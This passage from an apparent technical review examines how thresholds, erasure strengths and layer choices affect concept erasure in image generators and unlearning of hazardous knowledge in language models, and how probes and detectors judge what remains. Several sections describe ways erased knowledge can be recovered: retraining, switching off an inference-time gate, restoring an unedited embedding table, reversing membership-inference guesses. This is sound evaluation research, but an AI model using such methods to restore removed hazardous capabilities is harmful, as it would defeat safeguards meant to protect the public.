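| Violence | 88.3% | 78.3% | −10.0 |
| Self-harm | 58.3% | 50.0% | −8.3 |
| Shocking content | 93.3% | 63.3% | −30.0 |
| Illegal activity | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 |
| Harassment | 63.3% | 50.0% | −13.3 |
| Hate | 66.7% | 55.0% | −11.7 |
| Average | 73.6% | 63.8% | −9.8 |

Pictures also matched their prompts less well without the gate, with a CLIP score of 0.240 instead of 0.255. All the prompts tend to produce harmful pictures, and a gate can only reduce the number of steps with guidance, so this drop may seem surprising. Kil and colleagues attribute it to over-intervention, and timing probably contributes too, because early pushes are the most destructive.

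Illegal activity was the exception. The five-point gain is only three prompts and could be chance, but success on illegal activity also rose, from 46.7% to 65.0%, when Kil and colleagues erased all seven concepts at once, each with its own gate. The gate for illegal activity may have been missing prompts that the other gates caught. The guidance for the other concepts may also have suited these pictures better.

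Removing the gate is equivalent to lowering its threshold to −1, so the experiment compares one tuned value with one extreme value. It shows that the gate helps, but not how precisely the threshold must be set. Kil and colleagues also chose the guidance scales for the version with the gate. Without the gate, guidance runs from the first step, and a smaller scale might have worked better. If so, the experiment overstates the gate's benefit.

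The harm from false alarms is less clear. On ordinary prompts, the nudity version of EBSG had a CLIP score of 0.263, against 0.268 for the original model. The drop is small, but without a score for the ungated version on the same prompts, we cannot tell how much the gate helped.

### Gates on sparse autoencoder features

Both of these gates score the whole prompt or picture. Others score individual features inside the network, which come from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small additional network trained to turn a representation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuild the representation accurately from that list, with only a few features active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as dogs, and changing the feature affects only that thing.

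*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its method, SAEParate, uses an autoencoder with 20,480 features. To choose features for a concept, it compares each feature's share of the total activity on pictures of the concept with its share on other pictures, and selects those whose difference is above a chosen percentile. If the percentile is taken over all features, the 99.95th selects about ten, the 99.99th about two and the 99.995th about one.

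The percentile is therefore a constant of extent, because it determines how many features the method can change. The gate threshold is the selected feature's average activation at that generation step, which comes from the data and needs no tuning. If the activation is higher than average, the method replaces it with

multiplier × average activation on pictures of the concept × activation

The negative multiplier sets the erasure strength. Suppose the multiplier is −5 and a feature averages 0.5 overall, which is the threshold, and 2 on pictures of the concept. An activation of 0.4 stays the same, while an activation of 3 becomes −30 (3 × −5 × 2). An activation of 0.51 becomes −5.1, so small differences near the threshold can have large effects.

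Kim and colleagues use the average as the threshold to avoid suppressing features at random when activations are low. Conditional clamping, a related technique for language models, sets a feature to a fixed negative value whenever its activation exceeds a threshold, which needs to be above zero for the same reason. Features in these autoencoders are usually zero or positive, so with a threshold of zero, even a tiny activation triggers the edit. If the fixed value is −20, an activation of 0.1 changes by 20.1 and an activation of 10 changes by 30. Text barely related to the concept would then receive an edit about two thirds as large as the edit to text clearly about it.

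SAEParate's hardest test was erasing combinations of an object and a style, such as dogs in cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other objects in cartoon style. Kim and colleagues varied both the multiplier and the percentile. Unlearning accuracy measures how often a classifier no longer recognised the erased combination. The last column shows how often the classifier still recognised the related combinations at the 99.995th percentile.

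| Multiplier | Unlearning accuracy, 99.95th | Unlearning accuracy, 99.99th | Unlearning accuracy, 99.995th | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.4% | 88.0% |
| −3 | 81.0% | 86.8% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| −5 | 87.6% | 91.6% | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| −7 | 92.4% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| −9 | 94.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| −11 | 96.2% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 83.5% |

The multiplier had a much larger effect than the percentile. Changing the multiplier from −1 to −5 raised unlearning accuracy by more than 30 points at every percentile and lowered retention by about three points. Surprisingly, selecting fewer features usually erased slightly more, possibly because the lower-ranked features partly represent other content, so reversing them changes the picture without helping to remove the target.

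Kim and colleagues conclude that SAEParate does not need narrow tuning, because the average of unlearning accuracy and the two retention measures stays at about 87–88% across moderate and strong settings. As with Semantic Surgery, the average does not show the trade-off between unlearning and retention. At the strictest percentile, going from −5 to −11 raised unlearning accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered each retention measure by 1.8, which left the average almost unchanged.

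Their main results also suggest that tuning helps. For these, they chose a separate multiplier (from −1 to −11) and number of features (from 2 to 13) for each of the 50 combinations. Unlearning accuracy was 94.1%, about the same as with a shared multiplier of −7. But retention was 93.5% for other objects in the same style and 91.7% for the same object in other styles, compared with 84.6% for both in the sweep. If the two experiments used comparable test pictures, individual tuning improved retention by seven to nine points with little change in erasure.

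For single objects, the chosen multipliers varied even more. The multiplier was −0.1 for nine of the 20 objects, but −5 for flames and −10 for jellyfish. A sweep on one object would therefore be a poor guide to the best value for another.

How well the features separate concepts can matter more than any of these constants. If dogs and flowers in cartoon style activate the same feature, a gate on that feature can't remove one without affecting the other. SAEParate uses the same gate and suppression rule as an earlier method, SAeUron, but adds a penalty when training the autoencoder that groups pictures of the same concept together and moves different concepts apart. After SAeUron erased a combination of style and object, the classifier recognised other objects in the same style only 17.0% of the time, compared with 93.5% for SAEParate.

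### Interactions between threshold and strength

A threshold can change the size of the edit as well as whether it happens. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) erases concepts from models that predict velocities, such as FLUX.1. At each step, it compares the velocities for the unwanted concept and for a safe alternative, called the anchor. For an artist's style, for example, the concept is "a painting by" that artist and the anchor is "a painting".

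The difference between these velocities gives a direction from the anchor to the concept. Let a be how far the velocity for the user's prompt extends in this direction. If a exceeds a gate threshold g, the method pushes the velocity back towards the anchor by

k(a − g)

where k is the erasure strength. (Zhang and colleagues call the strength γ and write the threshold with the opposite sign, so g = 15 is their τ = −15.)

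The push is zero at the threshold and grows steadily above it. A borderline input therefore receives only a small edit, whereas in Semantic Surgery the edit jumps from nothing to half of the concept direction. The threshold also affects inputs far above it. At k = 3, raising g from 0 to 15 reduces the push by 45 for every input whose a is at least 15. The table shows the push for three settings.

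| a | k = 3, g = 15 | k = 2, g = 0 | k = 3, g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| 45 | 90 | 90 | 135 |
| 80 | 195 | 160 | 240 |

When a is 45, a strength of 3 with a threshold of 15 gives the same push as a strength of 2 with no threshold. The first setting pushes less when a is lower and more when a is higher. The two settings could therefore give similar results overall while treating individual prompts differently.

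Zhang and colleagues' results on FLUX.1 fit this pattern. They counted exposed body parts in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts and measured quality on ordinary prompts using CLIP score (higher is better) and FID (lower is better).

| Strength k | Threshold g | Body parts detected | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no erasure | – | 605 | 30.87 | 21.32 |
| 3 | 15 | 146 | 30.04 | 21.70 |
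| 2 | 0 | 155 | 30.18 | 21.91 |
| 3 | 0 | 52 | 28.60 | 23.66 |
| 2 | no gate | 22 | 24.83 | 41.54 |

Erasure with a strength of 2 and a threshold of 0 gave almost the same results on all three measures as erasure with a strength of 3 and a threshold of 15. Compared with a strength of 3 and a threshold of 0, both settings roughly tripled the number of detections and recovered about 1.5 points of CLIP score.

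The version without a gate had the fewest detections but did by far the most damage to ordinary pictures. Its results do not show what a very low threshold would do, because it differs in more than the threshold and adds a multiple of the full difference between the two velocities for every prompt.

Zhang and colleagues used a strength of 3 and a threshold of 15 for all their main experiments on nudity, objects and styles, which suggests that these values transfer between concepts. To save time, they also tested a version that computes the concept direction in advance from two sample prompts, with a strength of 6 and a threshold of 10. That version was about three times as fast but left 226 detections.

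The right threshold may also depend on the size of the picture, because a is proportional to the length of the velocity vector. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures of 512 × 512 pixels. Doubling the width and height would give the vector four times as many entries and, if their typical size stayed the same, twice the length. A prompt at the same angle to the concept direction would then have twice the a, so with a threshold of 15 the edit would be applied to many more inputs. A gate based on a cosine avoids this problem because a cosine doesn't depend on the vector's length.

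A schedule can also determine when erasure is applied. When Zhang and colleagues corrected only the first 8 of 28 steps, 212 detections remained, compared with 146 when they corrected every step. Correcting the first 8 steps achieved about 86% of the reduction from correcting all 28. In EBSG, by contrast, guidance from the first step did harm. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues kept their score-based gate during those 8 steps, so their method could still leave harmless images unchanged.

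Threshold and strength can compensate for each other, so sweeping only one of them can be misleading. Suppose an erasure on FLUX.1 must leave at most 160 detections and a CLIP score of at least 30. With the threshold at 0, a strength of 2 passes and a strength of 3 fails. Someone who tested only that threshold might conclude that 3 is too high, but it passes when the threshold is 15.

The SAEParate results can mislead in a similar way, because the effect of the percentile depends on the multiplier. Changing the percentile from 99.95 to 99.995 raised unlearning accuracy by only 0.6 points at a multiplier of −11, but by 5.2 points at −5. Someone who swept the percentile only at the strongest setting would therefore underestimate how much it matters at a weaker multiplier, which they might choose to protect other content.

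Safe Latent Diffusion's presets change several constants at once, so a difference between two presets does not show which constant caused it. Runs that vary threshold and strength in combination can separate their effects, but such runs are still rare. Zhang and colleagues' FLUX.1 comparison includes only three gated settings and omits a strength of 2 with a threshold of 15, so it cannot show whether strength has a larger or smaller effect at the higher threshold.

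## Erasure strength and layer choice in language models

A language model passes every token (a word or piece of a word) through dozens of layers, and the right erasure strength depends on the layer. The vectors that represent tokens differ in length between layers, so a coefficient that greatly changes a short vector may barely affect a long one.

### Representation misdirection and its coefficient

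Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to turn all text about an unwanted topic into roughly the same meaningless vector at one layer. The training loss is

L = E‖h(x_F) − cu‖² + αE‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

E means an average over examples. The text x_F is about the unwanted topic, and x_R is other text. At the chosen layer, h is the representation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the one in a frozen copy of the original. The target's direction is given by u, a random unit vector fixed before training, and its length is set by the steering coefficient c. The retain weight α sets the penalty for changing the representations of other text. If training succeeds, later layers receive nearly the same vector for every question on the topic, so the model has little information to answer from.

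Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied how c interacts with the choice of layer. They used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and tested the model on four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25%. At layer 7, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on biology and from 43.5% to 28.8% on cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%. Larger values of c erased more but did much more damage to general knowledge.

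With c still at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, representations of the unwanted text were shorter than c and grew towards it during training. In the later layers they were already longer than c, their length did not change, and the loss stayed high.

Simple geometry may explain this. Suppose training makes the model add cu to a perpendicular representation of length r without cancelling the original content. The cosine between the result and u is then c/√(r² + c²). If c is five times r, the cosine is 0.98 and the original content makes up little of the result. If c is a quarter of r, the cosine is 0.24, and the vector is only 3% longer and points in almost the same direction as before.

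Dang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that a larger c aligns representations with u. It is less convincing than their measurements because they solve for the c at which the edit changes the model's outputs least.

### Scaling the coefficient to the layer

Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU replaces c with β‖h₀(x_F)‖, so the target is always β times as long as the original representation. They tried values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 for β and reported results for 5. On Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by an average of 15.6 points more than ordinary RMU did at layers 11 to 31. At layer 7, its accuracy was 23.7% on biology and 55.0% on MMLU.

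The layer still mattered, however. The table shows biology accuracy on three other models after Adaptive RMU with the same β.

| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 64.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 35.2% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 26.1% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| 8 | 63.3% | 33.7% | 24.5% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 65.1% | 26.1% |
| 17 | 30.3% | 35.5% | 27.4% |
| 25 | 39.2% | 69.6% | 57.5% |
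| 31 | 64.8% | 70.4% | 66.0% |

Erasure failed at the last layer in all three models, even though the target was five times as long as the representation, so length alone cannot explain the outcome. On Yi-6B, erasure worked at layers 7 and 9 but not at layer 8. The failure at layer 8 could be due to an unlucky training run, which repeated runs with different seeds would test. Damage to other knowledge also varied by layer. On Mistral-7B, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.7% to 35.1% at layer 11 but only to 55.9% at layer 13.

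Settings that suit one topic can also be too strong for another. In Zephyr-7B, removing hazardous knowledge at layer 7 lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.1 points. When Dang and colleagues used the same settings to remove economics, law and physics, accuracy on the remaining subjects fell 19.5 points, from 58.9% to 39.4%.

The choice of text on which RMU preserves the model's activations can matter more than β. The successful runs used general Wikipedia text. With biology papers and code that resembled the unwanted material, Adaptive RMU had little effect at most layers, because the second term of the loss preserved much of what the first was meant to change. The main exceptions were layers 6 and 10, where it also reduced MMLU accuracy to about 30%.

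Later tests of RMU have used very different constants. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tried values of c from 30 to 1,000 and retain weights from 10 to 100. Their smallest c is nearly five times the 6.5 that Dang and colleagues used, and their largest retain weight is a twelfth of the earlier 1,200. RMU results from different papers may therefore not be comparable, as with ESD in image generators.

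### How far a steering vector pushes

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and add a vector αv while the model runs, where α is now the steering coefficient. Research on steering a model's personality or tone gives useful evidence about this coefficient, although such steering is usually meant to strengthen a trait.

In contrastive activation addition (CAA), v is the average difference between representations of text with and without a trait. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these vectors for several traits, such as humour and deception, in Llama-3.2-3B. Their lengths differed by a factor of up to 2.8 at layer 7, 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21, and the trait with the longest vector changed with depth. The same α at layer 7 can therefore shift the representation almost three times as far for one trait as for another.

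Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes this difference but not the overlap between vectors. At layer 14, the directions for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, while those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. Adding two unit vectors with coefficients of 1 moves a representation along each of them by 1 plus their cosine, which is 0.55 for the first pair and 1.46 for the second. Subtracting vectors to remove several concepts at once would raise the same problem, so coefficients tuned for each concept alone may be wrong for the combination.

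Ghasemi and colleagues calibrated α for CAA by searching for the largest value that kept the model's answers coherent. A coefficient chosen this way is already at the upper end of its usable range, so there is little room to increase it. Even at the calibrated value, steering Qwen-2.5-7B towards single personality traits lowered its average coherence from 93.8 to 83.7 out of 100.

Their own method, ORBIT, rotates the part of the representation that lies in the traits' directions without changing its length. In the same test, coherence was 88.8 and the traits were stronger than with CAA. They suggest that rotation helps because added vectors accumulate from layer to layer, which limits CAA to a few layers, while ORBIT can act at all of them. The rotation needs no coefficient, but the best-performing version also adds a small push whose size must be calibrated.

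### A joint sweep of layer and coefficient

GUARD-IT, from Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, also uses rotation, but to suppress knowledge. It groups the documents to be forgotten by topic and averages each group's representations at one layer. When a question is similar enough to one or more groups, a gate opens and the method combines their averages into a direction v. It removes the part of v that lies along the average representation of the text to be kept, then rescales v to the typical length of a representation. Finally, it computes

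h′ = (h − αv) · ‖h‖/‖h − αv‖

The last factor restores the original length. If h and v are perpendicular and equally long, an α of 0.2 turns the representation by about 11 degrees, 0.3 by about 17 degrees and 1 by 45 degrees. Because v scales with the model's own representations, α has a similar meaning in different models. Turani and colleagues used 0.2 for Llama models with one and three billion parameters and 0.3 for a Llama model with eight billion.

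They chose the layer and coefficient on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. A model first learns about all the authors through fine-tuning and must then forget some of them. The sweep covered ten values of α from 0.1 to 1.0 at different layers of the smallest Llama model, with 1% of the material to be forgotten. The main scores all run from 0 to 1. Utility measures knowledge of the other authors and of the real world, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of utility and forgetting. Fluency is a classifier's estimate of how likely answers about the forgotten authors are to be clean text.

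Early layers needed the least erasure strength. At α = 0.1, the combined score was between 0.52 and 0.67 at layers 1 to 4, but only between 0.13 and 0.39 at layers 9 to 14. Layers 1 and 2 also lost fluency first, falling below 0.7 by α = 0.2. At α = 0.2, layers 4 and 7 had the best combined scores (0.65 and 0.66) among layers with a fluency of at least 0.80. At α = 0.3 and above, no layer from 1 to 12 had a fluency above 0.70.

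Utility was 0.60 at every layer and coefficient, the same as before erasure. It stayed constant because questions about other subjects almost never open the gate, so they run through the unmodified model whatever the coefficient is. In a related test, the gate opened for 86% of questions about forgotten authors and 1% of unrelated ones. The coefficient affects only questions that open the gate, and only the fluency score shows the damage this causes.

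When Turani and colleagues removed the gate and used a single direction for every input, utility on the smallest model fell to 0.00 with the coefficient α at 0.2. On the three-billion-parameter model, it fell from about 0.67 to between 0.52 and 0.54. With the gate in place, utility still declined as α rose at gate thresholds of 0.3 or below, but it stayed constant at 0.5 and 0.6. A sweep of α with a well-set gate is therefore weak evidence of how much harm α could do if the gate opened by mistake.

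If fluency must be at least 0.80, the range of acceptable coefficients is narrow. On the smallest model at layer 4, a coefficient of 0.2 passes but 0.3 fails. The largest Llama model had a fluency of 0.82 at 0.3, so the limit differs between models even though the rescaling makes the coefficients comparable. The choice of α still matters when the representation's length is kept constant.

Erasing a concept too strongly can also reveal what a model was supposed to forget. In a membership-inference attack, an attacker tries to infer whether a text was in the training data, often from how well the model predicts it. Before GUARD-IT was applied, five such attacks identified the material to be forgotten almost perfectly, with an AUROC near 1.00. At α = 0.2, four of them scored about 0.25, below the chance level of 0.5, because the model had become worse at predicting the forgotten text than text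 it had never seen. An attacker who knows this can reverse the guesses and score about 0.75. A smaller α might bring the score closer to chance, but it would also suppress less of the content.

The best layer for GUARD-IT was about a quarter of the way through each Llama model (layer 4 of 16, 7 of 28 and 8 of 32). Turani and colleagues suggest that models encode facts about specific people and things earlier than the broader behaviours that steering usually targets, and that an early edit leaves more layers to turn the result into fluent text. RMU's success at early layers is consistent with this. Turani and colleagues used the same fraction for Gemma and Qwen models without repeating the layer sweep. On Gemma, forgetting came close to that of a model that had never seen the authors, but on Qwen it fell well short (0.39 against 0.52 on the smaller model). They attribute the shortfall to the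 range of coefficients they tried, though the choice of layer could also be a cause.

GUARD-IT was slightly better than RMU at removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. It lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, while RMU lowered it to 28.2%. MMLU accuracy was 58.1% after GUARD-IT and 57.5% after RMU. On TOFU, RMU removed very little, but Turani and colleagues ran it with a standard configuration, whereas they had tuned GUARD-IT's layer and coefficient on that benchmark. The tuning may partly explain the larger gap.

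### Editing the embeddings

The earliest place to intervene is before the first layer, in the table of embeddings where the model looks up a vector for each token. EMBER, the method of Suslik and colleagues, edits this table. It approximates the embeddings as sums of k shared directions, each of which contributes to only a few tokens. It then looks for directions that contribute much more to tokens found only in text about the concept than to tokens found only in neutral text, and asks another language model to confirm that they match the concept. For each affected token t, it computes

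e′ = e − δp

where e is the token's embedding, p is the part that comes from the concept's directions and δ is the erasure strength. At δ = 1, EMBER removes exactly the part it has identified.

Suslik and colleagues tested values of δ from 0.5 to 200 on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and heroin, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma, erasure improved quickly up to a δ of about 50 and more slowly after that, while coherence and knowledge of other subjects declined gradually. On Llama, erasure levelled off between about 50 and 100, and knowledge of other subjects started to fall more sharply at around 50.

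The best results need values far above 1. The table assumes that p is a tenth as long as the rest of the embedding and perpendicular to it. It shows the cosine between the edited embedding and two directions: the rest of the token's original meaning and the reverse of the concept.

| δ | Rest of the meaning | Reverse of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
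| 50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

In this example, a δ of 50 replaces most of the embedding with a vector that points away from the concept, and further increases barely change the direction. This would explain why erasure levels off, since both models rescale vectors before each layer uses them. Some of the edited models' answers also suggest that tokens can lose nearly all their meaning. After EMBER and another method were combined to erase Harry Potter from Gemma, the model responded to "Who is Hermione?" by calling "Who is" a very general question. But it could still answer a question about Prince Harry, perhaps because the concept makes up a smaller part of the embedding for "Harry".

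Suslik and colleagues cite the sweep as their reason for choosing δ separately for each concept. This is plausible because the concept's share of an embedding varies, and the useful δ should vary with it. But the curves are averaged over 18 concepts, so they cannot show how much the best δ differs between concepts. A comparison with one shared δ would be a more direct test. Separate tuning also adds noise, because they selected each δ using 50 questions about the concept, and an accuracy near 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

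The number of shared directions, k, is the method's rank. The table gives results for eight of the concepts, with δ retuned for each rank. Lower concept accuracy means better erasure, and accuracy on the questions about similar topics measures retention.

| Model | k | Concept accuracy | Similar topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 50 | 51.7% | 83.7% | 54.4% |
| | 100 | 48.7% | 82.0% | 53.6% |
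| | 200 | 53.7% | 85.3% | 53.9% |
| Llama | 100 | 35.3% | 87.7% | 63.6% |
| | 200 | 28.3% | 83.0% | 63.6% |
| | 400 | 54.3% | 87.7% | 62.9% |

A badly chosen rank left more of the concept in place but did not harm other knowledge, which Suslik and colleagues describe as failing safely. That is true for someone who mainly wants a working model, but someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge would probably consider weak erasure worse than harm to other knowledge. With too many directions, the concept may split into pieces that are harder to recognise as part of it.

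They also repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds on five concepts. Standard deviations ranged from 0.3 to 7.0 points across all the methods. CRISP, which suppresses sparse-autoencoder features, had the largest, and EMBER's were between 0.3 and 3.5. The three-point difference between ranks of 50 and 100 on Gemma could therefore be chance, but the 26-point difference between ranks of 200 and 400 on Llama is much too large to be chance.

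### Whether the knowledge is gone

Low accuracy after erasure can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer uses it. To tell which, Suslik and colleagues briefly trained the erased models on paragraphs that discussed the concept but did not contain the answers to the test questions. If accuracy then recovers, much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The table includes SNMF, a companion method that removes concept directions from weights inside the layers.

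| Method | Gemma, erased | Gemma, retrained | Llama, erased | Llama, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 29.2% | 42% | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 37.7% | about 44% | 29.1% | 35% |

Before erasure, accuracy was 73.3% on Gemma and 84.4% on Llama.

RMU brought Llama's accuracy below chance, but the model regained 47 points after retraining. SNMF with EMBER seemed to erase less, but the model regained only six points. Adding EMBER to RMU changed Llama's accuracy by 0.6 points right after erasure and by 23 points after retraining. The two versions would have looked nearly equal in a sweep that measured accuracy only right after erasure.

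These results compare erasure methods, but not different strengths of the same method. Suslik and colleagues ran the retraining test only at the δ they had selected for each concept, so it remains unclear whether a larger δ removes more knowledge or hides it better. The same question applies to c in RMU. According to Dang and colleagues, RMU resists an automated attack because the attack uses gradients to search for a prompt that restores the answer, and those gradients are close to zero when every question leads to nearly the same vector. A larger c may strengthen this effect, but blocking the search doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

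A model that fails one type of question can also retain knowledge that another type reveals. When Suslik and colleagues tuned CRISP's constants on open-ended questions about eight concepts, Gemma answered only 7.2% of such questions correctly, but 58.5% of the multiple-choice versions. When they tuned CRISP on multiple-choice questions instead, the multiple-choice score was 28.7%. For RMU, the type of question used for tuning made little difference (41.5% against 43.2%).

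GUARD-IT leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who can switch it off gets the original model back. EMBER's edit is permanent but has a possible weakness in models such as Gemma, which normally use the same table to read tokens and to predict them. EMBER edits only the copy used for reading, because even small changes to the copy used for prediction severely damaged the generated text. Someone with access to the weights could replace the edited copy with the intact one.

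## Detecting what remains: probes, classifiers and their cut-offs

Researchers call a concept erased when some classifier or detector fails to find it. Changing the settings of that classifier or detector can turn a failed erasure into a successful one, even if the network stays the same.

### Ten probes instead of one

Akbari and colleagues test the erased biographies with ten probes. Three are neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained from different random starting points. The other seven are support vector machines with different settings. Earlier studies had often used only the default neural network in the scikit-learn programming library.

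A support vector machine compares each new vector with labelled ones. The version used here has a Gaussian kernel, exp(−γd²), so a larger γ makes an example's influence fade faster with distance d. The constant C sets the penalty for training errors. The seven settings range from γ = 0.5 and C = 1 to γ = 10 and C = 10.

Suppose each vector is a single number, with men at 0, 1, 2, … and women at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, …. With γ = 0.5, neighbours have a similarity of 0.88, so the influences of men and women nearly cancel out. With γ = 10, their similarity is only 0.08, so each example has little effect on its neighbours and the classes are easy to separate. Gender can be fully recovered from these vectors, but a classifier that can only learn smooth patterns would miss it.

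Something similar may have happened in the trial where neural networks scored at chance and a support vector machine (γ = 10, C = 10) scored about 80%. Akbari and colleagues had erased gender with a single large encoder and skipped Obliviator's second step. When they then used that step to reduce the number of dimensions, newly trained neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The reduced vectors are a function of the earlier ones, so the reduction can't have added information about gender; the first networks had failed because the pattern was hard to learn.

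Akbari and colleagues also tried random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and a neural network with five hidden layers. Both detected less leakage than the original ten probes. This makes the ten probes a reasonable standard, although another type of classifier could still detect more.

As a further check, they measured the deeper network's accuracy on its own training examples. It fell close to chance as erasure progressed. A flexible classifier can often memorise its training examples, so this failure suggests that the vectors for men and women overlap. But the check depends on choosing a suitable probe, because a network that is hard to train may also fail on its training examples, and a flexible enough one can memorise almost any finite sample.

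### How a penalty on weights can hide a concept

A probe can also miss a concept that erasure has shrunk but not removed. A linear probe can undo the shrinkage with a larger weight, but many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights to avoid overfitting. If erasure shrinks the activations' component along the concept direction to 1% of its original size, the weight must be 100 times as large, and a penalty on the squared weight rises 10,000-fold.

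The table shows what this does to a logistic regression with scikit-learn's default penalty. The figures are calculated rather than measured, on the assumptions that the class means were originally two standard deviations apart, that 53.7% of the examples are men, and that no other direction matters.

| Size of the concept direction | Accuracy, 1,000 training examples | Accuracy, 100,000 training examples |
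|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 84% |
| 10% | 84% | 84% |
| 1% | 55% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 55% |
| 0% | 54% | 54% |

An evaluator who trained the probe on 1,000 examples would conclude that shrinking the gender direction to 1% of its original size had nearly erased gender. With 100,000 examples, the evaluator would conclude that gender was intact, because the probe's regularization penalty counts for less as the training set grows.

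When the penalty keeps the weight tiny, the slight majority of men determines almost every prediction. If the classes were equally common, even a tiny weight would put the boundary in the right place, and accuracy would stay at 84%. But real vectors have hundreds of other directions, and noise in those could obscure the small signal whether or not the classes are equally common.

Support vector machines, like HSIC, are sensitive to the scale of the vectors. If the gap between two classes shrinks from 2 to 0.02, vectors 0.02 apart have a similarity of 0.996 even at γ = 10. Evaluators can rescale the data to vary equally in every direction, or repeat the test with several penalties. Dividing every vector by its length does not help, since this rescales all its components equally.

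### When "close to chance" is still a leak

Simai and colleagues' autoencoder reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to 54.67%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". With n test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 53.7% is √(0.537 × 0.463 / n), so whether this 0.97-point difference is distinguishable from chance depends on n.

| Test examples | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
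|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.58 points | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 points | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 points | 1.9 |
| 99,000 | 0.16 points | 6.1 |

The gap becomes detectable at roughly 10,000 test examples, by the usual standard of about two standard errors. With only 1,000 examples, the same result would look like successful erasure. The leak would be unmistakable in a test set of about 99,000, which is a quarter of the full collection of biographies.

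A paired comparison can detect the leak with less data. The probe and the constant guess differ only on examples the probe labels "female". If the probe gives that label to 5% of 10,000 biographies, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22 points, so a gap of 0.97 points is more than four standard errors.

The chance level also varies slightly between versions of the dataset, because the share of men does. Saillenfest and Lemberger put it at 53.5%. Evaluators should use the share of men in their own test set as the chance level, since a difference of 0.2 points is a fifth of the supposed leak.

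Some probes score below 53.7%, the accuracy of always predicting "male", when they detect no information about gender. A probe that guesses at random but predicts "male" 53.7% of the time is right only 50.3% of the time. If such a probe reaches 53.7%, it has probably detected some information about gender. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels gives a fairer baseline.

Choosing the best of several results introduces another bias. The highest of ten independent measurements of the same quantity is, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. Akbari and colleagues' ten probes share the same data, so the bias is probably smaller there. Reporting the best of several erasure runs, as Simai and colleagues did, can make leakage look lower than it typically is.

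Even when a leak is certainly real, accuracy alone can't show whether it is harmless. A gap of 0.97 points could mean that the probe does slightly better than chance on many people, or that it identifies about 2% of the women with certainty and does no better than chance on everyone else. The second case would be a serious privacy failure for those women.

Accuracy can also miss a leak entirely. Suppose half of the vectors belong to a group that is 49% women, and the other half to a group that is 43.6% women. "Male" is still the best guess for everyone, so the best possible accuracy is 53.7%, which is the chance level. The AUROC would be about 0.53, which shows that the vectors contain information about gender.

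### Turning detector scores into counts

For image generators, evaluators usually count how many pictures still show the concept. To do this, they turn a detector's scores into yes-or-no answers.

| Detector | What it scores | When a picture counts |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | exposed body parts | score above 0.8 |
| Q16 | similarity to learned descriptions of inappropriate content | score above 0.7 |
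| VQA | probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the picture shows a theme | probability above 0.5 |
| CLIP | similarity to a text for each category | an unsafe category has the highest similarity |
| ImageNet classifier | which of 1,000 categories the picture shows | the erased object ranks first |

Kil and colleagues used the cut-offs shown for NudeNet and Q16. They set NudeNet's cut-off above its default because lower values flagged too many harmless pictures. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the VQA and CLIP rules in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. NSFW stands for "not safe for work". Lu and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier for objects.

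The last two rules have no numerical cut-off, but the list of alternatives affects their results in a similar way. In Chen and colleagues' CLIP test, the safe alternative was "an image". A more specific description of a harmless scene might match more pictures and lower the unsafe count.

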